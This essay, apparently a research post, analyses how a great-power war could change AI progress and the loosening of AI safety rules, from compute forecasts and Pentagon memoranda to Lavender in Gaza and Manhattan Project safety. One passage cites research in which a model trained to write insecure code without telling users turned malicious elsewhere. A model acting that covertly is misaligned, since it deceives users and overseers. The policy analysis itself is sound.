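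Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula in which algorithmic progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

By this formula, a lab that lost half its research chips would make progress at 73% of its old rate. Its rate would halve only if it lost nearly four fifths of them. The second column of results in the table therefore describes a severe diversion of chips, not just an end to growth. But the exponents are one forecaster's guess, and they don't account for good ideas getting harder to find.

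Some ideas also work only at large scale. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. If most progress works this way, labs with a fixed number of chips would run out of big gains.

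Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect is probably small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for growth in training runs to inflate the measurements much. He asks the companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right. Until they do, the table's figures for a simple end to chip growth are probably a little too optimistic.

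### When AI does the research

The newest evidence suggests that algorithms have become more important to AI progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on December 4 that much of the recent improvement in AI came from algorithms that achieve more with the same or less computing power, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have dominated recent progress, but still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

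OpenAI's figures show a similar acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predicted unseen computer code after the first stage of training. On a logarithmic scale, the models' errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This trend alone can't distinguish the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs.

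METR's study of Anthropic goes further toward separating them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubling of progress there, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli disputes that share, arguing that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and that counting those chips brings AI's share below half.

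How much a wartime chip shortage would slow AI progress depends on which side of this dispute is right. If AI caused most of the acceleration by doing research more cleverly, a lab with a fixed number of chips could keep much of its new speed. If the extra research chips were just as important, a shortage would slow the lab much more. Tadepalli's argument seems broadly right, because an idea has little value if nobody can test it. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, so a wartime lab would have to choose between running more of them and running more experiments.

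### What would have to be true for war to speed AI up?

If chip growth stopped, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow fiftyfold a year instead of tenfold to keep up the peacetime pace, under Epoch AI's best guesses. Under Tadepalli's formula, with the same research chips as before, that would take about 2.6 times as much research labor. AI might supply that labor, but it would also have done more and more research without a war, so only the extra help caused by the war would make up for the lost chip growth. A war that closed Taiwan's factories would therefore almost certainly lengthen timelines, unless it began when AI could already do nearly all of the research.

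If the war spared Taiwan, it could well speed up AI progress, but probably only modestly. If a government spent enough on AI to make training compute grow sevenfold a year instead of fivefold, a year's progress would take about 11 months. Forcing rival labs to share their algorithms might do more. If that made training three times as efficient, the labs would get a one-time gain of about three and a half months of progress.

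Even these gains require the government to use its extra chips for research and training rather than for running existing models for the armed forces. Generals who need help immediately may not want to wait for a better model. The researchers would also have to stay and work well, and the data centers would have to survive.

If war did slow AI progress, developers might have more time to make each generation of models safe before building the next. But safety researchers need the same chips as everyone else, and a government short of chips would decide whose work to cut, which might include safety research.

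## Which AI safety rules would loosen in wartime?

A chip shortage could limit safety work even if no rules changed, but companies and governments could also loosen the rules. Most rules on frontier AI already contain exceptions that a war would make easier to use, and changing many of the rules takes only a signature. In January 2026, seven weeks before the fighting with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon staff to weigh the risks of AI as though the country were already at war.

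### Company safety frameworks

The companies' safety frameworks allow them to loosen their rules if a rival moves ahead. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, and make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

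A war would make this exception easier to invoke and its conditions harder to enforce. If a Chinese lab went to work for the Chinese army, OpenAI could no longer read about the lab's safeguards. OpenAI would depend on American intelligence, which might exaggerate the lab's progress. The US government might also classify the adjustment, so OpenAI could not announce it.

Anthropic changed its policy more drastically in February 2026, dropping its promise to stop training a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It argued that a pause by one company would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. Anthropic still expects to delay a model if the company leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant, but in a close race with China it might never be sure enough of its lead to do so. The new policy appeared days before the war with Iran, so the war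 can't have caused it. It also appeared in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum to the company, though Anthropic attributed the change to competition and the lack of regulation.

### Government testing

Voluntary testing is even easier to end, because no federal law requires developers to test frontier models. In wartime, a company might decline to spend weeks with outside testers, or the government might move the testers to military work.

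The United States dropped its nearest thing to a federal AI safety requirement in peacetime. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A government at war might well bring such reports back to learn what the labs had. But its testers would probably care more about whether a model could break into enemy networks than about whether it deceived its developers.

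Trump also replaced Biden's rules on AI in national security. In June 2026 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The old memorandum directed government testers to examine at least two frontier models before release. Its guidance banned certain uses of AI and required risk assessments for others, although an agency could waive many of these requirements if they interfered with critical operations. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy and a classified annex.

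The old guidance also forbade agencies to take people out of decisions about using nuclear weapons. That principle remains a statement of policy in a defense act that Congress passed in 2024, so the president can't repeal it alone.

### Exemptions in European and state law

The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it applies in peacetime too. The act still covers a system meant for both banks and armies. A company can therefore exempt its military work by building a separate version for the army, and a war would give it more reason to do so.

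The act also lets national authorities allow a high-risk civilian system into use before its safety assessment is finished, "for exceptional reasons of public security". A war in Europe would surely qualify. In a war between the United States and China, Europe would have trouble enforcing the act. The European Commission can fine a company or restrict its sales in Europe, but neither penalty would matter much to an American lab whose main customer was the US government.

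California's SB 53 lets large developers change their safety frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They can also redact what they publish where national security requires it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. For example, if a Pentagon contract barred a lab from disclosing accidents in its military work, the lab would probably not have to report them to California. New York largely modeled the final version of its RAISE Act on California's law.

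These exemptions would remove military work from safety rules one contract at a time. The rules would still apply to other work, but in a long war, military work might become most of what the leading labs did.

### The Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026

The clearest example of wartime rules is a January 9 memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. In it, Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and told officials to treat the danger of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment".

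The memorandum doesn't define alignment. If Hegseth used the word as AI researchers do, he was accepting models that don't always behave as intended. But the sentence comes in a passage about how quickly the department adopts technology, so he could have meant agreement between offices. The technical meaning seems more likely in an AI strategy, but one phrase can't support a strong conclusion.

In his memorandum, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and told them to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". He also created a Barrier Removal Board that meets every month and has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The board can therefore cancel a safety test that is holding up a project if the test is required by Pentagon policy rather than by an act of Congress. The memorandum doesn't require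 the board to publish its waivers.

Congress does require some important tests. Federal law bars a major weapons program from full production until it has completed operational testing. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, both committee versions of the 2026 defense act required the Pentagon to develop AI governance frameworks and set up teams to assess models. The board can't waive any of those requirements that became law.

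But new weapons can avoid much of this scrutiny by taking a faster route. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* describes a June 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The report found that the Pentagon's independent testing office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programs, or about 14%, even though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand that work.

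### Thirty days to deploy

Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". The 30 days start after the developer has finished its own tests, so the deadline mainly reduces the time for the military's own checks.

Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 tasks, and military testers can try 1,000 tasks a month. They would have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once in three months of testing, but a 63% chance in one month. The memorandum's goal is to give three million staff access to leading models. If each of them gave the model one task a day, the mistake would happen about 3,000 times a day.

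Hegseth argues that users find faults quickly, and he wants their feedback "within days not years". He may well be right about office work, since three million people will find more faults than any team of testers. Relying on users is much worse for a targeting tool, because they might discover that it confuses ambulances with troop carriers only after an ambulance has been hit.

### Any lawful use

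The "any lawful use" clause removes a different kind of safety rule, the limits companies set on how customers may use their models. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put the clause into every contract for AI services. The law then becomes the main limit on use, and little of it deals specifically with AI. Many of the military's own AI rules are policies that the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress.

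Trump's June memorandum strengthened the policy by ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

The June memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that switches off a tool during a battle. But it would also stop a developer that found a dangerous flaw in a model from withdrawing or retraining the military's copy on its own.

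### A wartime footing before the war

All of this began before the war with Iran, so the memorandum supports the objection that war would add little to what rivalry has already done. American forces raided Venezuela six days before the memorandum, but its file numbers end in 25, which suggests that officials were already drafting it in 2025. Hegseth justified the haste by citing a race in military AI that he expects to last "for the foreseeable future".

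Oversight was weak even before Hegseth's order. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes another GAO report, published in October. The Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. That gap began before the Iran war and the January memorandum, so neither can explain it. In February 2026, the office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, and by April the Pentagon had still not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its own plan. Officials told the auditors that other work, such as writing guidance on generative AI, had delayed them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) adds that officials admit their AI weapons projects don't always closely follow the guidelines.

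Politics may explain part of the change, since a different president might have responded to the same rivalry with different rules. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

The June text is also no looser than January's on testing, although it came after the war with Iran began. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders standard methods for testing it. This suggests that combat had not convinced American leaders they could do without testing. But two documents by different officials are weak evidence, and the classified annex might have looser rules.

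A great-power war could still make a large difference. Hegseth could waive only his own department's rules, but Congress could also suspend the statutes, and it would be much more willing to do so if American ships were being sunk. Hegseth also had to ask his staff to imagine a war, and the people who now insist on a test might drop that demand in a real one.

### The autonomous-weapons directive

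*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out the Pentagon's main rules on weapons that choose their own targets. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". It requires realistic testing for every system it covers and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops get it. Among other things, they check that commanders can exercise judgment over its use, that it will stop or request human input if it can't finish an attack as intended, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. A substantially changed version needs a new review.

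The senior review covers fewer systems than one might expect:

| System | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks people on its own | Yes, before development and again before use |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a base | No |
| Software that proposes targets for an officer to select | No |
| An AI agent that breaks into enemy computers | No, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities |
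| A frontier model in training | No, because it is not a weapon system |

So the directive barely covers frontier AI unless someone puts a model inside a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for treating the software that links sensors, targets and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring some of the most important military uses of AI under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead recommends keeping the directive's basic approach and tightening its definitions.

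The directive contains its own wartime exception. In cases of "urgent military need", any of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgent need or put a time limit on the waiver. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the testing requirements stay in force, as does each armed service's duty to have lawyers review its new weapons. A commander who wanted to skip the tests too might be able to do so through the Barrier Removal Board, since the directive is Pentagon policy and not a statute.

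Outsiders don't know how well the review works even in peacetime. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of asking the Pentagon how it was carrying out the reviews. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) says the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having policies for these weapons, but calls it an inadequate response to their dangers.

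The directive may soon change. In a June memorandum, Trump told Hegseth to update it by September 3 and to review it every year. There is no sign that he has issued the new version, so the 2023 text was probably still in force at the start of December.

Annual reviews could improve the rules as the technology changes, or give officials a yearly chance to weaken them. Senator Ruben Gallego, who worries that the rules will be weakened, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon would do about the risks if its update to the autonomous weapons policy sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm.

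The Pentagon has been speeding up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a November memorandum meant to reform the slow process for buying and fielding them. Many of these weapons would already be exempt from the senior review, because they defend bases and vehicles, fire at machines, and have an operator supervising them. They are probably the safest place to start loosening the rules, since a gun that shoots at drones is less likely to kill the wrong person than one that shoots at people.

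### Review under fire in Gaza

The best evidence that fighting itself can loosen review of AI comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a program that scored Gaza residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

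According to the officers, the army used to reserve the label "human target" for senior commanders and vetted each one carefully. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, it extended the label to junior fighters, who were too numerous for analysts to investigate one by one. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved Lavender's lists for wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had little or no connection to an armed group.

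The Israeli army denied that Lavender was a list of confirmed fighters. It called the program a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they did. Six anonymous witnesses can't establish how the whole army behaved, but their accounts let us compare the same organization before and after a war began, which we can't do with the Pentagon's documents.

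A program like Lavender would probably not need senior review under the American directive, because a person makes the final choice of target. The directive calls for appropriate human judgment but sets no minimum time for it, so it isn't clear that a 20-second review would violate it.

### Testing at the front in Ukraine

In Ukraine, electronic jamming changed the human role more than any new policy did. Russian jammers often cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukrainian developers wrote software that takes over for the last stretch of the flight, after the pilot has picked a target. Kateryna Bondar, also of CSIS, reported in 2025 that this software raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though these figures are estimates, not the results of controlled trials. Once the software takes over, the pilot may be unable to call off the attack.

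Ukraine simplified its approval of new weapons during the war and moved much of the testing to the front. In July 2025 the government launched a program called Test in Ukraine, which invites foreign companies to send weapons for Ukrainian troops to try in combat. The war therefore made testing faster and more realistic but less controlled.

Deploying software early and fixing it after it fails works well for a cheap drone, because a failure usually just makes the drone miss its target, and the developer can send a correction the next week. It would work badly for a model whose worst failure happens once and can't be corrected.

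### The war with Iran

The war with Iran ought to be a better guide to American practice, because the United States was already using frontier models. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon pushed AI-powered systems into its large operations in Venezuela and Iran, which added to concern about the directive's update. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said in March that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

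Israel's army gives much the same assurance about Gaza. The important facts are how long American officers spent on each suggestion and how many they rejected, but no account as detailed as the Israeli officers' seems to have emerged. The Pentagon had also loosened its rules weeks earlier, so even good figures from Iran would need to be compared with figures from operations before January 2026 to isolate the effect of the fighting.

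### Using a model and training one

Nearly all this evidence concerns the use of finished AI systems. Lavender and Ukraine's drone software aren't frontier models, and a soldier who approves targets too quickly doesn't make the next frontier model more dangerous. The longtermist argument about war depends much more on how carefully developers train and test new models before anyone uses them.

Companies have also loosened their usage rules in peacetime. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, citing global competition over AI. Neither change meant that the company tested its models less thoroughly for dangerous capabilities.

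Looser rules on use can affect training when the customer wants a model that refuses less. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that refuse less often when working with classified material. The company said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. So a lab can train a more compliant model for the military without lowering its testing standards, at least in peacetime.

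The retraining itself could still do damage. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained only to write insecure code without telling the user also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Nobody has shown that removing a model's objections to military work has a similar effect, but a lab would need time to check, and a wartime customer might not allow that time.

In peacetime, the Pentagon has little financial power to hurry the labs. In July 2025 it offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, about 2% of what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure in a quarter. No lab is likely to cut its safety tests for that alone. In a great-power war, the government could offer far more money or use the Defense Production Act, which would also protect the labs from lawsuits over the result.

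There is no public evidence that war has changed safety work inside a frontier company. The closest case is Anthropic's new policy of February 2026, which preceded the Iran war. But the wars of the 2020s are a poor test, because no frontier lab risked being beaten by an enemy's lab. Ukraine, Russia and Israel had no frontier labs, and American labs were not worried that Iran would build superintelligence first.

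## How safely past wartime programs were run

The Manhattan Project scientists, who built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, feared that an enemy would build one first. Their program is therefore the best historical test of the claim that war lowers safety standards, and other American programs of the Second World War help to show whether its record was typical. Most of these programs have no peacetime record, so the most useful comparisons are with what the same people did after the war and with the Soviet bomb program that followed.

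Wartime programs may tend to guard against hazards that would defeat their purpose, while leaving workers, patients and neighbors exposed to other hazards.

### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 a few physicists met in Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause others, the fire could spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe did the first calculation and found such a fire "incredibly unlikely", according to a 1991 interview with him in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the problem more closely at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

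The physicists compared two rates. Very hot air would gain energy from fusing nitrogen and lose energy as radiation from its electrons. The fire could sustain itself only if the gains exceeded the losses, so they worked out a safety factor for each temperature:

safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second.

If this is above 1 at every temperature, the fire goes out.

The fullest surviving calculation is LA-602, a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They deliberately exaggerated the danger. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their most pessimistic version they assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they touched. Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it got that low only at around 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than inside an exploding fission bomb. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting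 the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that the energy losses always outweigh the gains.

The three physicists still called for more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They finished their report, LA-602, in 1946, after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 16, 1945. Bethe was certain long before the test, but the report can't show how thorough the earlier calculations were.

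Compton may have set a numerical limit on the risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would rather have accepted Nazi slavery than gamble with humanity's survival, and that he approved the test only after the odds came out slightly below a threshold. Horgan gives the threshold as one in three million, while others quote Buck's article as giving three in a million, which is nine times as high. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of ignition.

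There are good reasons to doubt Compton's supposed limit. It rests on a conversation 14 years after the test, and the physicists' method gives a ratio of losses to gains, not a probability. The larger danger was that the physicists had made a mistake. The same Berkeley group wrongly thought that an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error in the nitrogen calculation would have been over 300 times Compton's limit, though most errors would not have meant that the air would burn. Bethe also sounded less certain soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported.

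This is still the best example of wartime caution. Several physicists took a strange idea seriously, checked each other's work and leaned toward pessimism. But the check occupied only a few people and delayed nothing. Nobody knows how the project would have proceeded if the answer had been unclear.

### Radiation and the people exposed to it

The project's leaders also took ordinary safety seriously. The Nuclear Museum's *Safety* (2014) describes strict factory rules and a medical section that studied radiation's effects. Its doctors kept the prewar American exposure limit of 0.1 roentgen a day as the official standard. At Los Alamos, Louis Hempelmann regularly tested workers' blood, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project*.

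The Manhattan Project employed about 600,000 people and reported injury rates at its factories 62% below those of private industry. The Nuclear Museum, which takes these rates from the historian Alex Wellerstein, also reports 24 fatal accidents at Los Alamos between 1943 and 1946. Most happened in construction, and only four involved scientists. But the project calculated its own injury rates, which would not include cancers that appeared decades later.

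People outside the factories got much less protection. Radioactive waste reached the Columbia River from Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington State, and the Clinch River in Tennessee. Hanford also released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air, most of it in 1945, when managers were rushing to extract plutonium from used fuel. This iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so storing the fuel for another 40 days would have cut the release by about 97%. Hanford stored fuel for longer and added filters after the war, which suggests that the 1945 releases are one of the clearest signs that wartime haste lowered a standard. But in December 1949 it deliberately released a large cloud of radioactive iodine in an experiment meant to help detect Soviet plutonium factories.

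Doctors also experimented on patients to protect the workers. To estimate how much plutonium a worker had absorbed, they needed to know how quickly the body excretes it, so they injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between April 1945 and July 1947. A presidential advisory committee reported in 1995 that there was almost no evidence the patients had consented. Fifteen of the 18 were injected after Japan surrendered, so the war can't explain most of the injections, though it may explain why the experiment began.

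### Trinity's fallout and the plutonium core

The organizers of the Trinity test concentrated on the explosion and began to take fallout seriously only in the last few months. The Army stationed radiation monitors and soldiers with trucks around the site, but did not warn nearby residents, because the test was secret. President Truman wanted a result during his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, so the test went ahead on July 16 despite overnight storms. The next day, monitors found a ranch family missing from their maps in one of the most contaminated areas, but they evacuated nobody.

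Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, warned that the dust had been a potentially serious danger up to 90 miles away. He recommended that any future test site have no residents within 150 miles. In 2020, researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers.

After Trinity, Los Alamos again considered whether the country could test bombs on its own territory without endangering Americans, and Reines reviewed what was known about fallout in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*. In 1951 the government opened a test site in Nevada with towns well inside Warren's 150 miles, and it continued open-air tests there long after the Korean War ended. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was evidently enough, even without a war, for the government to keep repeating the mistake of testing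 too close to towns.

The two most famous deaths at Los Alamos also came after the fighting. Physicists there measured how close a piece of plutonium was to starting a chain reaction by surrounding it with material that reflected neutrons back into it. They called this "tickling the dragon's tail", and Barton Hacker took the title of his history of the project's radiation safety, *The dragon's tail* (1987), from the phrase. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian, working alone at night, dropped a brick onto the assembly and received a fatal dose. Nine months later, Louis Slotin received a fatal dose from the same plutonium core when the screwdriver he was using to hold apart two halves of a metal shell slipped.

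Los Alamos tightened its rules after Daghlian's death, but it stopped doing these experiments by hand only after Slotin's. The dangerous habits began during the war, when the laboratory had no time to build remote equipment, and they continued even though it had the time by May 1946.

### Germs at Camp Detrick

The hazards of the American germ weapons program were hard to ignore because its products could infect the people making them. *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021) describes a 1942 report that suggested looking for weapons among the diseases most notorious for infecting laboratory staff, since a germ that spread easily through a laboratory might also spread from a bomb.

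Camp Detrick in Maryland, the program's main laboratory, opened in April 1943 and had a separate safety division by September. The Army's official history, *Biological Warfare Research in the United States* (Cochrane, 1947), describes the division's work in detail. Staff showered when they left contaminated areas, sterilized their clothes with steam and burned the air from some equipment before releasing it. Inspectors took swabs to find leaks. Safety researchers used high-speed photography to show that routine techniques, such as blowing liquid out of a glass pipette, could spray germs into the room.

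Some safety measures failed. Detrick gave 205 people an anthrax vaccine, then stopped using it because there was no evidence that it worked. Secrecy made medical care worse, since nobody told the hospital's nurses what kind of place they were working in. In October 1944 the hospital admitted three people who had been exposed to a cloud of anthrax, and its doctors didn't suspect anthrax. The camp later brought in its own scientists to help diagnose patients and wrote procedures for each disease.

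Yet secrecy was also a reason for caution. Cochrane notes that even a few cases of an unusual disease near the camp could have revealed the program. Vogel argues that Detrick's safety equipment began partly as a way to keep the program secret and became one of its main legacies to open science. Researchers there later developed sealed safety cabinets and "hot suites", rooms that use air pressure to keep germs in, according to Military Health System's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick* (2015).

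Detrick had 60 confirmed infections among almost 4,000 people in 28 months of wartime work, or about two a month. In the six months after September 1, 1945, it had 19, or about three a month, although the staff fell from 2,273 at the end of the war to 865 by December. The laboratory clearly did not become safer as soon as the war ended, but its work had also changed. There were 25 anthrax infections during the war and none in those six months, while cases of brucellosis, which can take months to appear, rose from 7 to 10.

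Outdoor tests are better evidence that war lowered standards. Cochrane writes that the program had accepted dangers to people and wildlife that "would not be permitted in peacetime". That prediction was too optimistic, because the Army continued open-air tests into the 1960s. Kreston's *Base X* recounts how British wartime anthrax trials left the Scottish island of Gruinard dangerous for decades.

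### The anthrax factory that never made anthrax

The Army designed the Vigo plant, near Terre Haute, Indiana, to fill 500,000 four-pound anthrax bombs a month. In November 1944, its managers decided not to use live anthrax until they had tested the plant thoroughly and trained the staff.

Staff at the Vigo plant first tested the equipment with water, finishing in April 1945. In June they began growing a harmless relative of anthrax to show where the real germ might escape. Engineers numbered every possible leak in the pipes, both on the drawings and on the equipment, so that they could trace a positive swab to its source. They also planned to keep sheep at 13 places around the production area to warn of escapes. Japan surrendered before the trials were finished, and Vigo never made anthrax. The plant had leaked during the trials, and a later head of production for the weapons program doubted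 that it could have made anthrax safely.

This was due more to timing than to caution. The historian Barton Bernstein found plans for about 50,000 bombs a month by the summer of 1944 and 250,000 by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nazi Germany Was Planned Target*. But the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, which ran the program, didn't take over the site until May 1944, and then had to convert it from an Army munitions plant built in 1942. Skipping the trial with the harmless germ would have saved only a few months of a delay that was already about a year.

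The need for the bombs was shrinking too. The Army had hurried its program because of intelligence that Germany might load anthrax or botulinum toxin into rockets. Investigators who followed the Allied armies into Europe found that Hitler had allowed only defensive research and that little had come of it. Vigo's managers therefore never had to choose between a safety trial and a weapon that commanders urgently wanted. They deserve credit for planning the trials during the war, but they might have been less willing to wait for them if Germany had had germ bombs.

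### Jaundiced soldiers and broken ships

Other wartime programs missed serious hazards that directly harmed the war effort. In 1942 the US Army vaccinated its troops against yellow fever, partly because it feared the disease would reach Asia. Some batches contained human blood serum as a stabilizer, and the serum carried the hepatitis B virus. *Medical Virology of Hepatitis B* puts the toll at 50,000 clinical cases and probably 280,000 unrecognized infections. *The Absence of Yellow Fever in Asia* gives a lower count of nearly 27,000 cases. It also reports that the Japanese army turned out not to have the yellow fever virus.

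The fault in the vaccine predated the wartime campaign. Researchers in Brazil had already linked jaundice to the serum and removed it from their own vaccine in 1940. But mass vaccination made a small hazard much larger, because soldiers did not fall ill until 14 or 15 weeks after their injections, so doctors could give the contaminated vaccine for three months before seeing the first case.

The Army acted quickly once soldiers fell ill in March 1942. Investigators traced the cases to particular batches, and in April the Army stopped using vaccine that contained serum. The Rocky Mountain Laboratory in Montana supplied a serum-free version. *Aspects on the history of transmission and favor of distribution of viruses* describes blood tests on some of the veterans about 40 years later. Among those who had received suspect vaccine without becoming jaundiced, 70% had antibodies that showed a past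 infection, compared with 6% of those whose vaccine contained no serum.

The United States built 2,710 Liberty ships to replace the cargo ships that German submarines were sinking. Shipyards welded the hulls instead of riveting them, which helped cut the average construction time from about eight months to about six weeks. But the steel became brittle in cold water, and cracks often started at the square corners of the cargo hatches. A crack could run through a welded hull without meeting a riveted joint that might stop it.

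In January 1943 a new welded tanker, the *Schenectady*, broke almost in two while tied up in calm water. The Navy set up an investigation that spring. Shipbuilders rounded the hatch corners, improved their welding and added riveted strips to stop cracks, and serious fractures became much rarer. The investigation's final report covered 4,694 welded merchant ships of several types. About a fifth had developed fractures, but only eight had been lost, with 26 deaths.

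Haste may have been the right choice here. Submarines sank more than 1,000 Allied merchant ships in 1942 alone, so waiting for perfect hulls would probably have cost more lives than the fractures did. The same could be true of some military AI, such as software that shoots down incoming missiles. Haste is much harder to justify for a system whose failure would harm far more people than its delay would.

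### The Soviet bomb program

The Soviet Union built its first bomb mostly in peacetime and harmed its workers far more than the Manhattan Project did. Its main plutonium factory, Mayak in the Urals, started up in June 1948. Mayak's official daily radiation limit was about the same as the American one and added up to roughly 30 rem a year. In 1949 the average worker at its reactor received about 94 rem, three times that amount. Doctors eventually diagnosed more than 1,500 workers with chronic radiation sickness. The factory also dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water.

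Early in 1949, the tubes that held the Soviet reactor's uranium fuel began to leak. The managers had too little uranium to replace the load, so they had workers pull out tens of thousands of radioactive fuel pieces for reuse. This protected the fuel and the schedule but exposed the workers to radiation. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb that August.

The Soviet Union was not at war, so war can't be the direct cause of this. Rivalry is a better explanation, since Stalin was desperate to end the American monopoly on the bomb. The type of regime also mattered. Workers could not strike or speak to newspapers, managers were afraid of the secret police, and prisoners did much of the construction. But radiation doses fell steeply during the 1950s, after the country had its bomb and better equipment, even though the one-party state and the rivalry remained.

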